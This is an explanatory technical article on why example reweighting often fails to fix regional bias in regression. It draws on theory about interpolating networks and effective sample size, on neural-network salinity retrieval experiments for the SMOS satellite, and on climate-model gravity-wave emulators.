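In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) proved a much more general result for regression with squared error. (ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary unweighted training.) The result concerns overparameterised models, which have more parameters than training examples and can usually fit every example exactly (interpolation). The weighted loss is then zero whatever the example weights, but many parameter settings achieve this, and they give different predictions for new inputs. Zhai and colleagues asked which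 of these settings training finds.

For a linear model f(x) = θ·x, where θ is the list of parameters, one step of weighted gradient descent is

θ ← θ − η Σ q_i (f(x_i) − y_i) x_i

where η is the step size and q_i is the weight of example i. Each step adds some multiple of each training input to θ. The weights change the multiples, but they can't add any other direction. The total change in θ is therefore always a combination of the n training inputs, with n unknown coefficients. Fitting n examples exactly gives n equations, and if the inputs are linearly independent, these have only one solution. Training that reaches zero error must end there.

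For example, take a model with three parameters that all start at zero. The inputs (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) have true values of 1 and 3. After any number of steps the parameters have the form

θ = a (1, 0, 1) + b (0, 1, 1) = (a, b, a + b)

An exact fit requires 2a + b = 1 and a + 2b = 3, so a = −1/3 and b = 5/3. The weights do not appear in these equations, so the trained model predicts 8/3 for a new input of (1, 1, 1) whether the second example had a weight of 1 or 1,000. The parameters (1, 3, 0) also fit both examples and would predict 4, but gradient descent from zero never reaches them.

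Zhai and colleagues confirmed this with a 784-parameter linear model trained on six images of handwritten digits, five 0s and one 1. They compared ordinary training, importance weighting, and a method that keeps raising the weight of whichever group has the higher loss. In all three cases, the training loss went to zero and the parameters converged to the same values.

The theorem extends to very wide networks through the neural tangent kernel. The parameters of such a network barely move during training, so it behaves almost like a linear model whose inputs are the gradients of its predictions. As the network gets wider, the difference between the final predictions of weighted and unweighted training shrinks towards zero for any new input. This holds if both start from the same parameters, the step size is small enough, and the example weights settle at positive values.

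A network that interpolates has no bias on its training examples in any regime. Its bias on new cases depends on how it fills the gaps between those examples, and the gaps are usually wider in a rare regime. Zhai and colleagues' theory holds that the final fit depends on which examples are in the training set and on the starting parameters, so they suggest adding data or starting from a network already trained on a large dataset.

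The theorem has limits that matter for ordinary regressors. Practical networks have finite width and can develop new internal features during training, which the kernel description leaves out. An exact fit also reproduces any measurement noise in the true values, which developers usually try to avoid. No regressor can fit two examples with identical inputs but different true values, so in that case weights keep the effect described earlier for hidden regimes. A network with far more examples than parameters generally cannot fit them all exactly.

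### Fading weights in classifiers

Much of the evidence on fading weights comes from classification. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs, with weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. The weights strongly affected predictions early in training, but after 1,000 epochs the share of images labelled as dogs had no clear relation to them. By then, an average of 82 percent of the differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image, with each model's label decided by a majority vote over nine runs. Single runs that differed only in their random starting point agreed 78 percent of the time.

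Removing images from one class did change the final predictions, and weights did not undo the change. In a network that interpolates, dropping examples therefore differs from giving them smaller weights, even though both have the same average effect on the loss. The network must still fit an example exactly when its weight is small, but not when it has been dropped.

The fading was often too slow to matter in normal use. Developers typically fine-tune the language model BERT for three or four epochs, but with the more extreme weights, its predictions took more than 100 to settle.

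Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that weights change the speed but not the final direction of a linear classifier when a straight boundary can separate the classes. Where no such boundary exists, the weights do affect the result. The reason differs from the one in regression. Typical classification losses fall roughly as exp(−m), where m measures how far an example lies on the correct side of the boundary. They never reach zero, so m keeps growing. A weight w only shifts m by a constant:

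w exp(−m) = exp(−(m − ln w))

Even a weight of 256 shifts m by just 5.5, which becomes negligible as m grows.

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, replied that weights fade because of this exponential tail, not because of overparameterisation. They replaced the tail with one that falls as a power of m, such as 1/m. A weight then rescales m instead of shifting it, so it still has an effect however large m becomes. With weights, their loss improved test accuracy by as much as 9 percent over the standard loss.

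This remedy does not carry over directly to regression. Squared error reaches zero at finite parameter values, so the shape of its tail does not affect the final fit. For a linear model, using another loss that is lowest at an exact fit would not help either, because every step would still be a combination of the training inputs.

### Early stopping, penalties and small models

Weights still affect the fitted model if training ends before the model has fitted everything. In the two-regime example, 60 percent of the rare regime's error remained at t = 5.1 without reweighting, compared with 8 percent when the regimes had equal weights. Developers commonly stop training when the average error on held-out data stops improving. If those data follow the natural distribution, the common regime largely determines when training stops, and the rare regime may still be far from its best fit.

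The penalty on large parameters described earlier has a similar effect, and it shrinks the smallest regimes most. Suppose a regime has m examples, each with weight w, and its own parameter b. If training minimises the weighted sum of squared errors plus λb², the fitted value is

b = ȳ × w m / (w m + λ)

where ȳ is the average true value of the regime's examples. With λ = 10 and a weight of 1, a regime with 990 examples keeps 99 percent of its average, while one with 10 examples keeps only 50 percent. Raising the weight of the ten rare examples to 99 brings both regimes to 99 percent.

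The weight removes the shrinkage but makes b more sensitive to the noise in the ten examples. Suppose the examples scatter around the regime's true mean with a standard deviation of 1. The weight cuts the expected squared error of b from 0.275 to 0.098 if that mean is 1, but raises it from 0.048 to 0.098 if the mean is 0.3. Extra weight therefore helps when the rare regime differs strongly from what the model would otherwise predict, and hurts when the difference is small compared with the noise.

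Zhai and colleagues proved that a weak penalty does not preserve the effect of weights in very wide networks. If the penalised network's training loss still falls below a small value ε, its predictions differ from those of the unweighted, unpenalised network by at most an amount of order √ε. In the six-image experiment, all three methods reached the same parameters with a penalty strength of 0.1. With a strength of 10, they reached different parameters, but the training loss no longer reached zero. Byrd and Lipton similarly found that a penalty on squared parameters restored some of the effect of weights in classifiers, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not.

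*High-Dimensional Kernel Methods under Covariate Shift* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that reweighting in kernel ridge regression acts as data-dependent regularisation. It can lower the variance of the fit, and its effect on bias depends on the strength of the penalty. *Computational Efficiency under Covariate Shift in Kernel Ridge Regression* (2025) reviews proofs that the earlier result, that unweighted training is optimal for well-specified models, extends to kernel ridge regression if the penalty is well chosen. In the example above, reducing the penalty λ from 10 to 0.1 would let the ten rare examples keep 99 percent of their average without any extra weight.

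A model too small to fit all its training data also continues to respond to weights, as the straight line through the origin did. A regressor that clearly responds to weights may therefore be too simple, heavily penalised or only partly trained. Training it for longer or enlarging it could reduce the bias in rare regimes without worsening the fit in common ones, if there are enough rare examples to learn from.

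### How much ten examples can support

Suppose a dataset has 990 common examples and 10 rare ones, and the analyst gives the two groups equal total weight. Each common example gets a weight of 1 and each rare one a weight of 99. The effective sample size measures how much precision such unequal weights cost:

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

The effective sample size here is 1,980² / 99,000, or about 40. *Reconstructing and resampling* (2025), a guide for gravitational-wave researchers, credits the measure to Kish (1965). The formula comes from the variance of a weighted average. If the examples have independent noise with the same variance σ², their weighted average has variance σ² Σw² / (Σw)², which here is the same as for a plain average of about 40 examples.

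Almost all of that variance comes from the ten rare examples, because they carry half the weight. When m rare examples carry half the total weight, the effective sample size cannot exceed 4m, so adding a million common examples would still leave it at about 40.

Softening the weights with a power between 0 and 1, as in the straight-line example, gives these results for this dataset:

| Power | Weight of a rare example | Rare share of total weight | Effective sample size |
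|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 9.9 | 9% | 600 |
| 1 | 99 | 50% | 40 |

Compared with no weights, a power of one half reduces the effective sample by 40 percent and gives the rare regime nine times its natural share. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) points out that choosing a single power ignores uncertainty about how much to correct, and proposes averaging over models instead.

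Weighting by many inputs worsens the loss of precision. Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, proved that in the large-sample limit, adding input variables to the density ratio never raises the effective sample size. They also showed that a smaller effective sample size loosens a standard bound on the error in the target distribution.

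The decline can be steep. Suppose each input is Gaussian and independent of the others, and its mean shifts by one standard deviation between training and use. Correcting for one such input leaves 37 percent of the effective sample, but correcting for five leaves 0.7 percent, or 67 examples out of 10,000. Maia Polo and Vicente recommend selecting the relevant inputs before computing weights. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) computes weights from a learned, lower-dimensional summary of the inputs for similar reasons. In its analysis, failing to correct for a shift that matters for the prediction causes bias, and correcting for an irrelevant shift adds error.

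The formula is only a rough guide. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, showed that its usual derivation relies on many assumptions and approximations. The formula uses only the weights, so it still gives 40 even if the rare examples are much noisier than the common ones. It is also of little use for a network that interpolates, where the weights no longer affect the fit and the number of distinct rare examples matters more.

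Repeating examples can make a small sample look larger than it is. If ten rare measurements have independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, their average is typically off by about 0.32. Including each one 99 times gives 990 rows, but every copy has the same noise, so the average is still off by the same amount. With 990 independent measurements, the typical error would be about 0.03. Repetition can also cause overfitting, as it did in a climate emulator described below.

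Statisticians count this error as variance, because another set of ten measurements would have given a different average. But the finished regressor was trained on only one set, so the error adds the same offset to every prediction in that regime and is therefore part of the regional bias. With 100 independent rare measurements instead of ten, the typical offset would fall to 0.1.

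## Controlled experiment: equalising the training set for sea-surface salinity

Ammar and colleagues tested most of this theory in a single experiment on satellite salinity measurement. They wrote their study before the European Space Agency launched its SMOS (Soil Moisture and Ocean Salinity) satellite in 2009. They presented the main results at a conference that year, but the study only appeared online in 2016. They trained small neural networks on different selections from one simulated ocean and tested them all on the same global data, so the differences in regional bias come mainly from the make-up of the training set.

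### Estimating salinity from microwaves

SMOS measures the faint microwave radiation that the sea surface emits, expressed as a brightness temperature, the temperature at which an ideal emitter would radiate equally strongly. Salt changes this radiation slightly by altering the electrical properties of seawater. Water temperature and wind also affect it, so the networks received both as inputs alongside the brightness temperatures. They predicted salinity in practical salinity units (psu), which are close to grams of salt per kilogram of water.

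The satellite views each point on the sea from several angles, and the number of angles depends on the point's distance from the satellite's track. Ammar and colleagues sorted points into ten classes and designed a network for each. The class 1 network, for points near the track, received 23 brightness temperatures, while the class 8 network received three. The researchers interpolated the measurements to fixed angles, which also smoothed out 30 to 60 percent of the noise. In class 1, the remaining noise had a standard deviation of about 1 kelvin.

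No SMOS measurements existed yet, so the true values came from the MERCATOR ocean model. Ammar and colleagues took one day from each of 12 months, between latitudes 65°S and 65°N, and used a physical model to calculate the brightness temperatures for each point. They added realistic noise to all the inputs, including 1 °C for water temperature and 2 metres per second for wind, but not to the true salinities.

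The test set consisted of all 12 days. The training examples came from the same days, but the first training set contained only 2 percent of the points, so nearly all the test cases were new to the network trained on it. The test could not show how the networks would perform in another year, or with real radiation that differed from the physical model.

### Errors with a representative sample

The first training set was a random sample of 32,492 points, with most salinities close to 34 psu. The class 1 network had no global bias, and its errors had a standard deviation of 0.50 psu. But it overestimated water fresher than 33 psu by 0.76 psu on average and underestimated water saltier than 35 psu by 0.16 psu. Noisy inputs cause this shrinkage toward the mean. The slope of predicted against true salinity was 0.81 in class 1 and 0.64 in class 8, where the network had fewer readings.

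These biases matter because SMOS maps average many measurements, over areas of 100 by 100 kilometres and periods of 30 days, to reach a target precision of 0.1 to 0.2 psu. Averaging 25 measurements with independent errors would reduce the spread from 0.50 to 0.10 psu but would leave the regional biases unchanged.

Ammar and colleagues divided the ocean into boxes measuring 1° of latitude by 1° of longitude and counted those with a bias of more than 0.2 psu in either direction. With the representative sample, the figures in their table add up to 40 percent of boxes, but they give 50 percent in the text.

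### Ten examples in every bin

Shrinkage weakens when the true values in the training set are more spread out. Ammar and colleagues therefore wanted salinity to vary as much as possible at each temperature and wind speed, while keeping every condition that occurs in the ocean. As a compromise, they built an equalised training set with ten examples in each occupied bin. The bins were 0.2 psu wide in salinity, 0.5 °C in temperature and 1 metre per second in wind speed. They sampled at random from bins with more than ten examples and repeated examples in bins with fewer, which gave 270,000 examples in about 27,000 bins.

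They later tried three modifications, described below. The table compares all five set-ups for the class 1 network. "Low" and "high" are the percentages of boxes with a bias below −0.2 psu and above +0.2 psu, respectively.

| Training set-up | Global bias (psu) | Spread (psu) | Slope | All boxes: low / high | North of 45°S: low / high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representative sample | 0 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 21% / 19% | 16% / 19% |
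| Equalised set | −0.06 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 25% / 10% | 5% / 10% |
| Equalised set, then further training on badly fitted bins | −0.08 | 0.67 | 1.02 | 21% / 3% | 4% / 3% |
| Mixed set | 0 | 0.53 | 0.90 | 12% / 9% | 6% / 9% |
| Two networks combined | −0.03 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 10% / 4% | 4% / 3% |

Equalising the training set raised the slope from 0.81 to 1.03, and from 0.64 to 1.02 in class 8. North of 45°S, the share of boxes with a large bias fell from 35 to 15 percent. But the spread of the errors grew from 0.50 to 0.64 psu, which raised the mean squared error on the natural distribution by about 65 percent. The theory of noisy inputs predicts this trade-off between bias and spread.

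The exchange can still be worthwhile for monthly maps. If the errors were independent, a spread of 0.64 psu would require averaging 41 measurements instead of 25 to reduce the error to 0.10 psu. The representative sample is better for someone who needs the best estimate from a single measurement at a typical location.

Over the whole ocean, however, the share of boxes with a large bias fell only from 40 to 35 percent, and the share biased low rose from 21 to 25 percent. Boxes north of 45°S can account for at most 5 of those 25 percentage points, so at least 20 must come from the far south. The far south contains about a fifth of the ocean boxes in the test set, so the network must have underestimated salinity across most of it.

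The overall slope does not reveal this problem. The far south is fresher than the average ocean, so underestimating its salinity steepens the fitted line and may be part of the reason the slope exceeded 1. Within water colder than 5 °C, the slope remained below 0.6 even after the further training.

### Why the far south got worse

Ammar and colleagues attribute the southern bias to the weak signal in the south and to the lower share of southern examples in the equalised set.

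Cold water gives a weak salinity signal to begin with. *Satellite-based regional Sea Surface Salinity maps for enhanced understanding of freshwater fluxes* (González-Gambau, Olmedo and colleagues, 2025) cites figures from earlier work in which the brightness temperature changes by about 0.5 kelvin per psu at 15 °C but by only 0.3 kelvin per psu at 5 °C. The far south averages about 6 °C.

Its salinity also hardly varies, with a standard deviation of only 0.3 psu. At 0.3 kelvin per psu, brightness temperature varies by about 0.09 kelvin, which matches the figure Ammar and colleagues report for typical southern conditions. The noise is more than ten times as large. By the formula for the shrinkage factor, a single reading with 1 kelvin of noise would keep less than 1 percent of the salinity signal. Averaging 23 readings with independent noise would raise this to only about 16 percent, and averaging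 helps less in practice because the noise at neighbouring angles is correlated.

With so little information in the brightness temperatures, a network does best to predict roughly the average salinity of the training examples with the same temperature and wind. That average depends heavily on where the examples come from. In the representative sample, the far south supplied 82 percent of the examples colder than 10 °C, so their average salinity was close to the southern value. The network was therefore fairly accurate in the far south, even though it could barely measure salinity there.

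Equalising cut the southern share of cold-water examples to 41 percent. The far south covers a huge area, but its salinities are mostly between 33.5 and 35 psu, so they fill only a few bins. Colder regions in the north have more varied salinity and fill many more. With ten examples per bin, the number of examples from a region depends on how varied its water is and hardly at all on its area.

A hypothetical example shows the size of the effect. Suppose southern water has a salinity of 34.0 psu, other cold water averages 33.0 psu, and the inputs cannot distinguish the two.

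| Share of southern examples | Best prediction (psu) | Bias, far south | Bias, other cold water |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 33.82 | −0.18 | +0.82 |
| 41% | 33.41 | −0.59 | +0.41 |

Equalising the training set halves the error in the other cold regions and triples it in the south. This example exaggerates the conflict, because the real inputs did carry some information, but the real errors moved in the same directions. The far south became biased low, while the cold waters north of 40°N improved.

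Both the benefit and the damage probably came from balancing by salinity, which is the target. Balancing only by temperature and wind would have left the average salinity at each combination of the two about the same. Latitude was not an input; if it had been, the network could have learned different average salinities for northern and southern water at the same temperature.

### What each repair did

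Ammar and colleagues first tried to correct the errors with an idea from boosting, a family of methods that concentrate training on cases a model gets wrong. They selected the bins where the network's bias exceeded 0.2 psu, which held 57 percent of the equalised examples, and continued training on those alone. They started from the network's existing parameters to preserve what it had already learned.

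The badly fitted bins were mostly at the edges of the range of conditions, which agrees with the theory that equalising leaves a bias there. The extra training removed most of this bias. North of 45°S, the share of boxes biased high fell from 10 to 3 percent, and 93 percent of boxes ended with a bias smaller than 0.2 psu. The far south did not recover, because the selection still worked bin by bin and raised that region's share of the cold-water examples only from 41 to 44 percent.

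The next attempt used a mixed set, also of 270,000 examples, that followed the natural distribution for water colder than 10 °C and the equalised one for warmer water. Estimates for the far south became about as accurate as they had been with the representative sample, but those for cold waters north of 40°N got worse again. When Ammar and colleagues added further training on the badly fitted bins, estimates improved in the north but worsened in the south. Every training mix they tried favoured one hemisphere over the other in cold water.

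The mixed set was still a good compromise. Compared with the representative sample, it cut the share of boxes with a large bias from 40 to 21 percent and raised the spread only from 0.50 to 0.53 psu. Ammar and colleagues kept much of the benefit of equalising, with little increase in spread, by restricting it to warm water, where the signal is stronger.

The last repair used two networks to avoid the conflict. The one trained on the representative sample handled latitudes south of 50°S, and the one with the further training handled everything north of 45°S, with a gradual blend in between. (The paper describes the reverse assignment, but only this one fits its stated aim of improving the far south.) The share of boxes with a large bias dropped to 14 percent, the lowest of the five set-ups. The spread was 0.58 psu, and a visible seam remained where the two networks met.

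Using two networks succeeded because the choice between them depended on latitude, which neither had as an input. The result is probably somewhat optimistic, because Ammar and colleagues chose the latitude limits after seeing maps of the test-set errors, then measured the combined errors on the same test set.

### 8,000 examples instead of 270,000

Ammar and colleagues also trained the network on a smaller equalised set of 8,000 examples. This gave a spread of 0.65 psu and a slope of 1.02, compared with 0.64 psu and 1.03 for the full set. They concluded that the distribution of the training data matters more than the amount. Because 8,000 examples could cover fewer than a third of the 27,000 bins, the network must have filled in the rest from neighbouring conditions.

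The simulation made this easier than it would be with real data. One physical model generated every example, so the relationship was smooth and consistent everywhere. The true salinities were also exact, so the repeated examples had no measurement error. Ammar and colleagues recommended rechecking the effect of training-set size with real SMOS data. They did not report regional biases for the small set, and the bias in one region could differ even if the spread and slope were similar, as happened in the far south.

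Cutting the training set by 97 percent hardly changed the slope. This supports one conclusion from the theory, that shrinkage comes from noise in the inputs. If it came from too few examples, the cut should have made it much worse.

### Oversampling fresh water in a later network

Jang, Han and colleagues (2024) more recently used a method similar to Ammar and colleagues' equalising. In *Deep learning-based gap filling*, they trained a network to fill the gaps in daily salinity maps from SMAP, a NASA satellite launched in 2015. Each training example was a square patch of ocean about 1,000 kilometres across. With five days of past maps as input, only 9 percent of the patches had a mean salinity below 30 psu. Jang and colleagues included these patches up to four times, with a little random noise added to the inputs and true values, which raised their share to 28 percent.

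They then compared the filled maps with 7,758 measurements from Argo floats, which drift through the ocean and record temperature and salinity. The table gives the root mean square error, with the bias in brackets, both in psu.

| Past days used as input | No oversampling | Twice | Three times | Four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.316 (−0.21) | 0.246 (+0.07) | 0.244 (−0.06) | 0.237 (+0.01) |
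| 5 | 0.256 (−0.09) | 0.245 (−0.07) | 0.247 (+0.07) | 0.241 (+0.03) |
| 7 | 0.263 (−0.11) | 0.505 (−0.33) | 0.238 (0.00) | 0.384 (+0.29) |

Oversampling helped with three or five days of input, but the results with seven days were erratic. Jang and colleagues suspect that noise accumulates over the longer sequence. The seven-day results vary so much that differences of 0.01 psu elsewhere in the table may not mean much. Floats that dive to 2,000 metres rarely sample shallow coastal water, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether oversampling improved the estimates for fresh water, as it was meant to.

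Maps of the Amazon plume gave more direct evidence. With five days of input, more oversampling brought the filled values closer to the original ones and reduced the blurring of fresh patches. Most of the remaining blurring was between 30 and 33 psu, where river water mixes with the sea.

The quality of the inputs mattered far more than oversampling. All the networks in the table used SMAP maps that an earlier model had corrected using direct ocean measurements. With the uncorrected maps, the errors ranged from 0.627 to 0.813 psu, and oversampling gave no consistent improvement.

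### Regional bias in the retrievals of 2025 and 2026

Salinity in the Southern Ocean is still difficult to measure, and for the same reasons. González-Gambau and colleagues list weak sensitivity in cold water and low variability among the main obstacles to measuring it with SMOS, along with interference from sea ice. They calculate salinity with a physical model instead of a neural network, so they have no training set to rebalance. They reduce the noise and correct the remaining bias directly.

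Nodal sampling, one of their processing steps, identifies the points in each image where contamination is lowest and cuts the general noise in the brightness temperatures by about half. Unlike a change in the training mix, lower noise does not favour one region over another.

To correct bias, they group measurements taken under the same conditions, such as location, flight direction and viewing angle, and find the typical value of each group. The difference between a new measurement and this typical value shows how salinity has changed. They take the long-term level from an established average of past ocean measurements. This removes any constant bias at a location, but the satellite then contributes only the changes.

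More than 150 kilometres from the ice, the finished nine-day maps had almost no bias. Their differences from measurements by sensors on marine mammals had a standard deviation of 0.22 psu. Errors were larger near the ice.

In *Enhancements on the Latitudinal and Seasonal Bias Corrections*, Garcia-Espriu, Olmedo and colleagues (2025) derived extra corrections for the latitudinal and seasonal biases that remained after this kind of processing. ESR's *OISSS Product Notes v3* describes a dataset that combines data from three satellites, adjusting each satellite's data separately to match measurements taken in the ocean. Such adjustments work best where direct measurements are plentiful, so they may again be less accurate in rare conditions.

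Neural networks can also learn the corrections. Wu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Correction of SMAP L2 Sea Surface Salinity*, trained one on pairs of satellite and ocean measurements. They added a term to the loss that converts each predicted salinity back into a brightness temperature and compares it with the satellite's reading. The conversion uses different wind parameters for each of four latitude bands. In the Atlantic, the root mean square error was 1.398 psu for the original satellite product, 0.402 psu for an ordinary network and 0.282 psu for the network with the physical term.

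Errors again fell on average but rose in some places. Wu and colleagues compared the absolute errors before and after correction in 9,548 grid cells of the tropical Atlantic. The ordinary network did not reduce the error in 17 percent of the cells, compared with 8 percent for the network with the physical term. In the Pacific, the network with the physical term had an error of 0.561 psu for water between 30 and 32 psu and 0.238 psu for water between 32 and 38 psu.

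In the high-latitude Pacific band, the network had the lowest root mean square error of the four bands, 0.118 psu, but explained the smallest share of the variation in salinity. Both can be true because salinity varies so little there. Wu and colleagues report that their method becomes less effective at higher latitudes and recommend specialised training for those regions.

Another approach is to add inputs where the main signal is weak. In *Expanding high-resolution sea surface salinity estimation from coastal seas to open oceans*, Sung, Kim and colleagues (2025) estimated salinity around East Asia from the colour of the water, which reveals river water near the coast but is a weak guide to salinity in the open ocean. They found that adding water temperature and the salinity from an ocean model made up for the weak colour signal offshore. The network also took location as an input, so it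 could treat similar colours differently in different seas. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) report in a conference poster, *AI-Driven Global Sea Surface Salinity Retrieval from Ocean Color*, that most earlier methods based on ocean colour worked only in the region they were built for.

Researchers who estimate wind from satellites still adjust the training targets to help with rare extremes. *A physics constrained network for daily gap free gridded wind* adds a physical term to the loss and enhances the high-wind training values, because earlier estimates from the same satellites were systematically too low in strong winds.

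Reporting errors by region has also spread beyond ocean measurements. *Compact prior-residual neural networks generalize OCO-2 XCO2 retrievals across viewing modes* (2026), which estimates atmospheric carbon dioxide from satellite spectra, gives the mean error for every 10-degree band of latitude with at least 30 observations. Improving the model's inputs by adding 30 numbers per spectral band to summarise the measured light cut the root mean square error over the ocean for 2021–2025 from 1.47 to 0.89 parts per million.

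Measuring salinity in cold water remains an open problem. Participants at a meeting of salinity researchers in May 2026 named better accuracy in cold water as a goal for future missions (Fournier, Lee and Gaube, 2026, *2026 Ocean Salinity Science and Technology Meeting Report*). They also noted that accuracy may matter more than fine resolution in the Southern Ocean, because salinity changes there are small. CryoRad, a mission that the European Space Agency is considering, would measure microwaves between 0.4 and 2 gigahertz to get a stronger salinity signal from cold polar water.

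## Controlled experiments: rare gravity waves in climate-model emulators

In the salinity experiments, noisy inputs limited what any network could learn. Two more recent experiments avoid this problem. In each, a neural network learns to reproduce a formula from a climate model, so the true values are exact and the inputs contain no measurement noise.

### Waves too small for the grid

Atmospheric gravity waves are ripples that form when a storm or a mountain pushes air upward until it is denser than its surroundings and sinks back. The waves carry momentum, and where they break they speed up or slow down the wind, an effect called gravity-wave drag. Climate models often divide the atmosphere into columns about 100 kilometres wide, and many gravity waves are too small to register at that resolution, according to a Stanford news article (Chrobak, 2026). The models therefore estimate the drag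 from the wind, temperature and other conditions in each column, using a simplified formula called a parameterisation. The strong winter winds around Antarctica usually break down in mid-November, but because of this approximation, climate models predict that they break down in December.

An emulator is a network that imitates such a formula, usually to save computing time. Haslauer, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpretable Neural Networks to Predict Momentum Fluxes of Orographic Gravity Waves* that emulators inherit the limitations of the formulas they imitate. This matters little in a study of data imbalance, which measures the network's errors against the formula rather than against real waves.

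An exact formula gives one answer for each set of inputs, so if the network receives all of those inputs, the conditional mean is the formula's output. Weights cannot change this ideal fit, even if they depend on the true drag. If rebalancing changes the errors, the cause must be a network that is too small, a penalty on its parameters, unfinished training or a shortage of examples.

### Columns without waves

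Sun, Pahlavan and colleagues, in *Data Imbalance, Uncertainty Quantification, and Transfer Learning in Data-Driven Parameterizations* (2024), emulated three formulas from the Whole Atmosphere Community Climate Model (WACCM), which cover gravity waves from convection (rising air in storms), weather fronts and mountains. Each formula had its own network, with ten hidden layers and about 3 million parameters. They simulated ten years in WACCM under pre-industrial conditions. They trained the networks on the first six years, using 2,000 randomly chosen times from each of 55,296 columns, and tested them on the last two.

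The convective formula gives zero drag unless convection is active, so only 7.6 percent of columns have any convective drag, most of them in the tropics. A separate network could have filtered out the zeros first, but Sun and colleagues wanted methods that would also work on real-world data, where weak waves are everywhere and separating zero from non-zero drag would not be enough.

Their first attempt performed poorly, with predictions clustered around zero. They had rescaled the data in the standard way, dividing the drag at each height by its standard deviation at that height. The predictions improved considerably when they instead divided the drag at all heights by a single number, the largest standard deviation at any height.

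Such a choice of scale acts as a set of weights. Let e_z be the error in the drag at height z, s_z the standard deviation of the drag there, and s_max the largest of these standard deviations. The two versions of the loss add up different terms:

standard scaling: (e_z / s_z)²

single scale: (e_z / s_max)² = (s_z / s_max)² × (e_z / s_z)²

With the single scale, if the drag at one height varies a tenth as much as at the most variable height, that height counts a hundredth as much as before. The loss then depends mainly on the heights where large drag occurs. Sun and colleagues also rescaled the wind inputs in the same way, so the weights may not explain the whole improvement. An earlier study of simpler formulas had found little difference between the two methods. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the milder imbalance in that study.

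Even with the better scaling, the network fitted the largest events poorly, because most training columns still had no drag. Sun and colleagues therefore dropped zero-drag columns until the share of columns with drag rose from 7.6 to 50 percent, which cut the training set to about 15 percent of its original size. The study's preprint, *Data Imbalance, Uncertainty Quantification, and Generalization via Transfer Learning in Data-driven Parameterizations* (2023), reports that training became about seven times as fast.

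They also tried a weighted loss, sorting columns into 20 bins by their largest drag and giving each column a weight inversely proportional to its bin's frequency. The last bin holds everything beyond the 99th percentile, which keeps the weights from growing without limit in the tail. In the printed formula, the weight multiplies the error before squaring, so a column from a bin ten times as rare counts a hundred times as much.

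Sun and colleagues measured accuracy on test data they had not rebalanced, using R-squared, the share of the variation in the true drag that the predictions explain. With resampling alone, R-squared was 0.931 for all the data but only 0.72 for the largest 0.1 percent of drag values. Adding the weighted loss raised R-squared for the largest values to 0.77 and lowered the overall figure slightly, to 0.925. Since weights cannot change the ideal fit here, the small overall drop suggests that the network had not reached it. R-squared does not separate bias from random spread, so it is unclear from these figures how much of the gain for the largest values came from reduced bias.

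Frontal waves occur in 8.5 percent of columns, only slightly more than convective waves, but they were much easier to learn. The frontal network reached an R-squared of 0.9 with standard scaling and no rebalancing. Sun and colleagues point out that frontal waves are spread over a wider area and that their source varies more smoothly than convective heating. Their result is further evidence that a regime's share of the data poorly predicts how well a network will fit that regime.

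Mountain waves were the hardest to emulate. The first network had an R-squared of 0.29 and completely missed the rare large events, even though Sun and colleagues had trained it only on columns over land. When they sorted these columns into six clusters, 97.5 percent fell into a single cluster with almost no drag. Columns whose largest drag exceeded one standard deviation of all mountain-wave drag made up 6.1 percent of the total. Sun and colleagues thinned out the rest until the two groups were balanced, and R-squared rose to 0.80.

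Part of this improvement may have come from extra data. According to the preprint, Sun and colleagues enlarged the large-drag group by drawing on all the columns from the six years, instead of only the 2,000 sampled times per location. This could have given the network almost nine times as many distinct large-drag examples. The experiment therefore changed the balance of the data and also added more of it, two steps that Rolf and colleagues treat separately.

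### A climate outside the training data

Sun and colleagues also tested the emulators in a simulation with four times as much carbon dioxide and a sea surface 4 °C warmer. The formulas stayed the same and only their inputs changed, so this was a case of covariate shift. The frontal emulator still performed well, with R-squared falling only from 0.97 to 0.95, but the convective emulator did not.

| Convective emulator | R-squared, all data | R-squared, largest events |
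|---|---|---|
| Original climate | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| Warmer climate, no retraining | 0.79 | 0.36 |
| Warmer climate, one layer retrained | 0.91 | 0.51 |

To find out why, they measured how far the outlying values of each input lay from the average of the training data. They used the Mahalanobis distance, which extends the idea of "number of standard deviations from the mean" to several variables at once. In the warmer climate, this distance was 3.6 times as large for convective heating, which generates the waves, but only 1.1 times as large for the corresponding frontal input. For temperature in the frontal data it was 1.5 times as large, but this did little harm. The convective emulator apparently failed because it had to extrapolate to much stronger heating than its training data contained.

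Reweighting the old examples could not supply the missing conditions, so Sun and colleagues used transfer learning, in which an already trained network continues training on a small amount of new data. They retrained only the first of the ten hidden layers, using one month of output from the warmer climate, equal to 1.4 percent of the original six years. This restored most of the overall accuracy. Retraining the last layer improved accuracy only marginally, and retraining the first two layers together was no better than retraining the first alone.

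The largest events improved less, probably because a single month contains few of them. When Sun and colleagues retrained with the weighted loss, R-squared for these events rose from 0.51 to 0.68. Weighting helped considerably once the new data included some examples of the rare regime.

Sun and colleagues built three versions of the emulator that predict a range of values for each input instead of a single one. In the original climate, wider ranges generally went with larger errors. In the warmer climate, two versions made much larger convective errors without a matching increase in the width of their ranges. The third version, based on a variational autoencoder (a network that first compresses its inputs into a random, lower-dimensional summary), produced ranges that widened more and were therefore a better indicator of error.

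Bouabid, Hassanzadeh and Ferrari (2026), in *Fine-tuning Earth System Emulators for Accurate Extreme Precipitation Projections*, briefly retrained an emulator of a whole climate model, which had inherited that model's biases, to improve its projections of heavy rainfall. In a controlled test, a high-resolution climate model stood in for reality. Retraining only on data from the historical period corrected the biases in heavy rain both for that period and for a much warmer climate. Sun and colleagues faced a different problem, because their convective emulator had learned a correct formula but lacked examples of strong heating.

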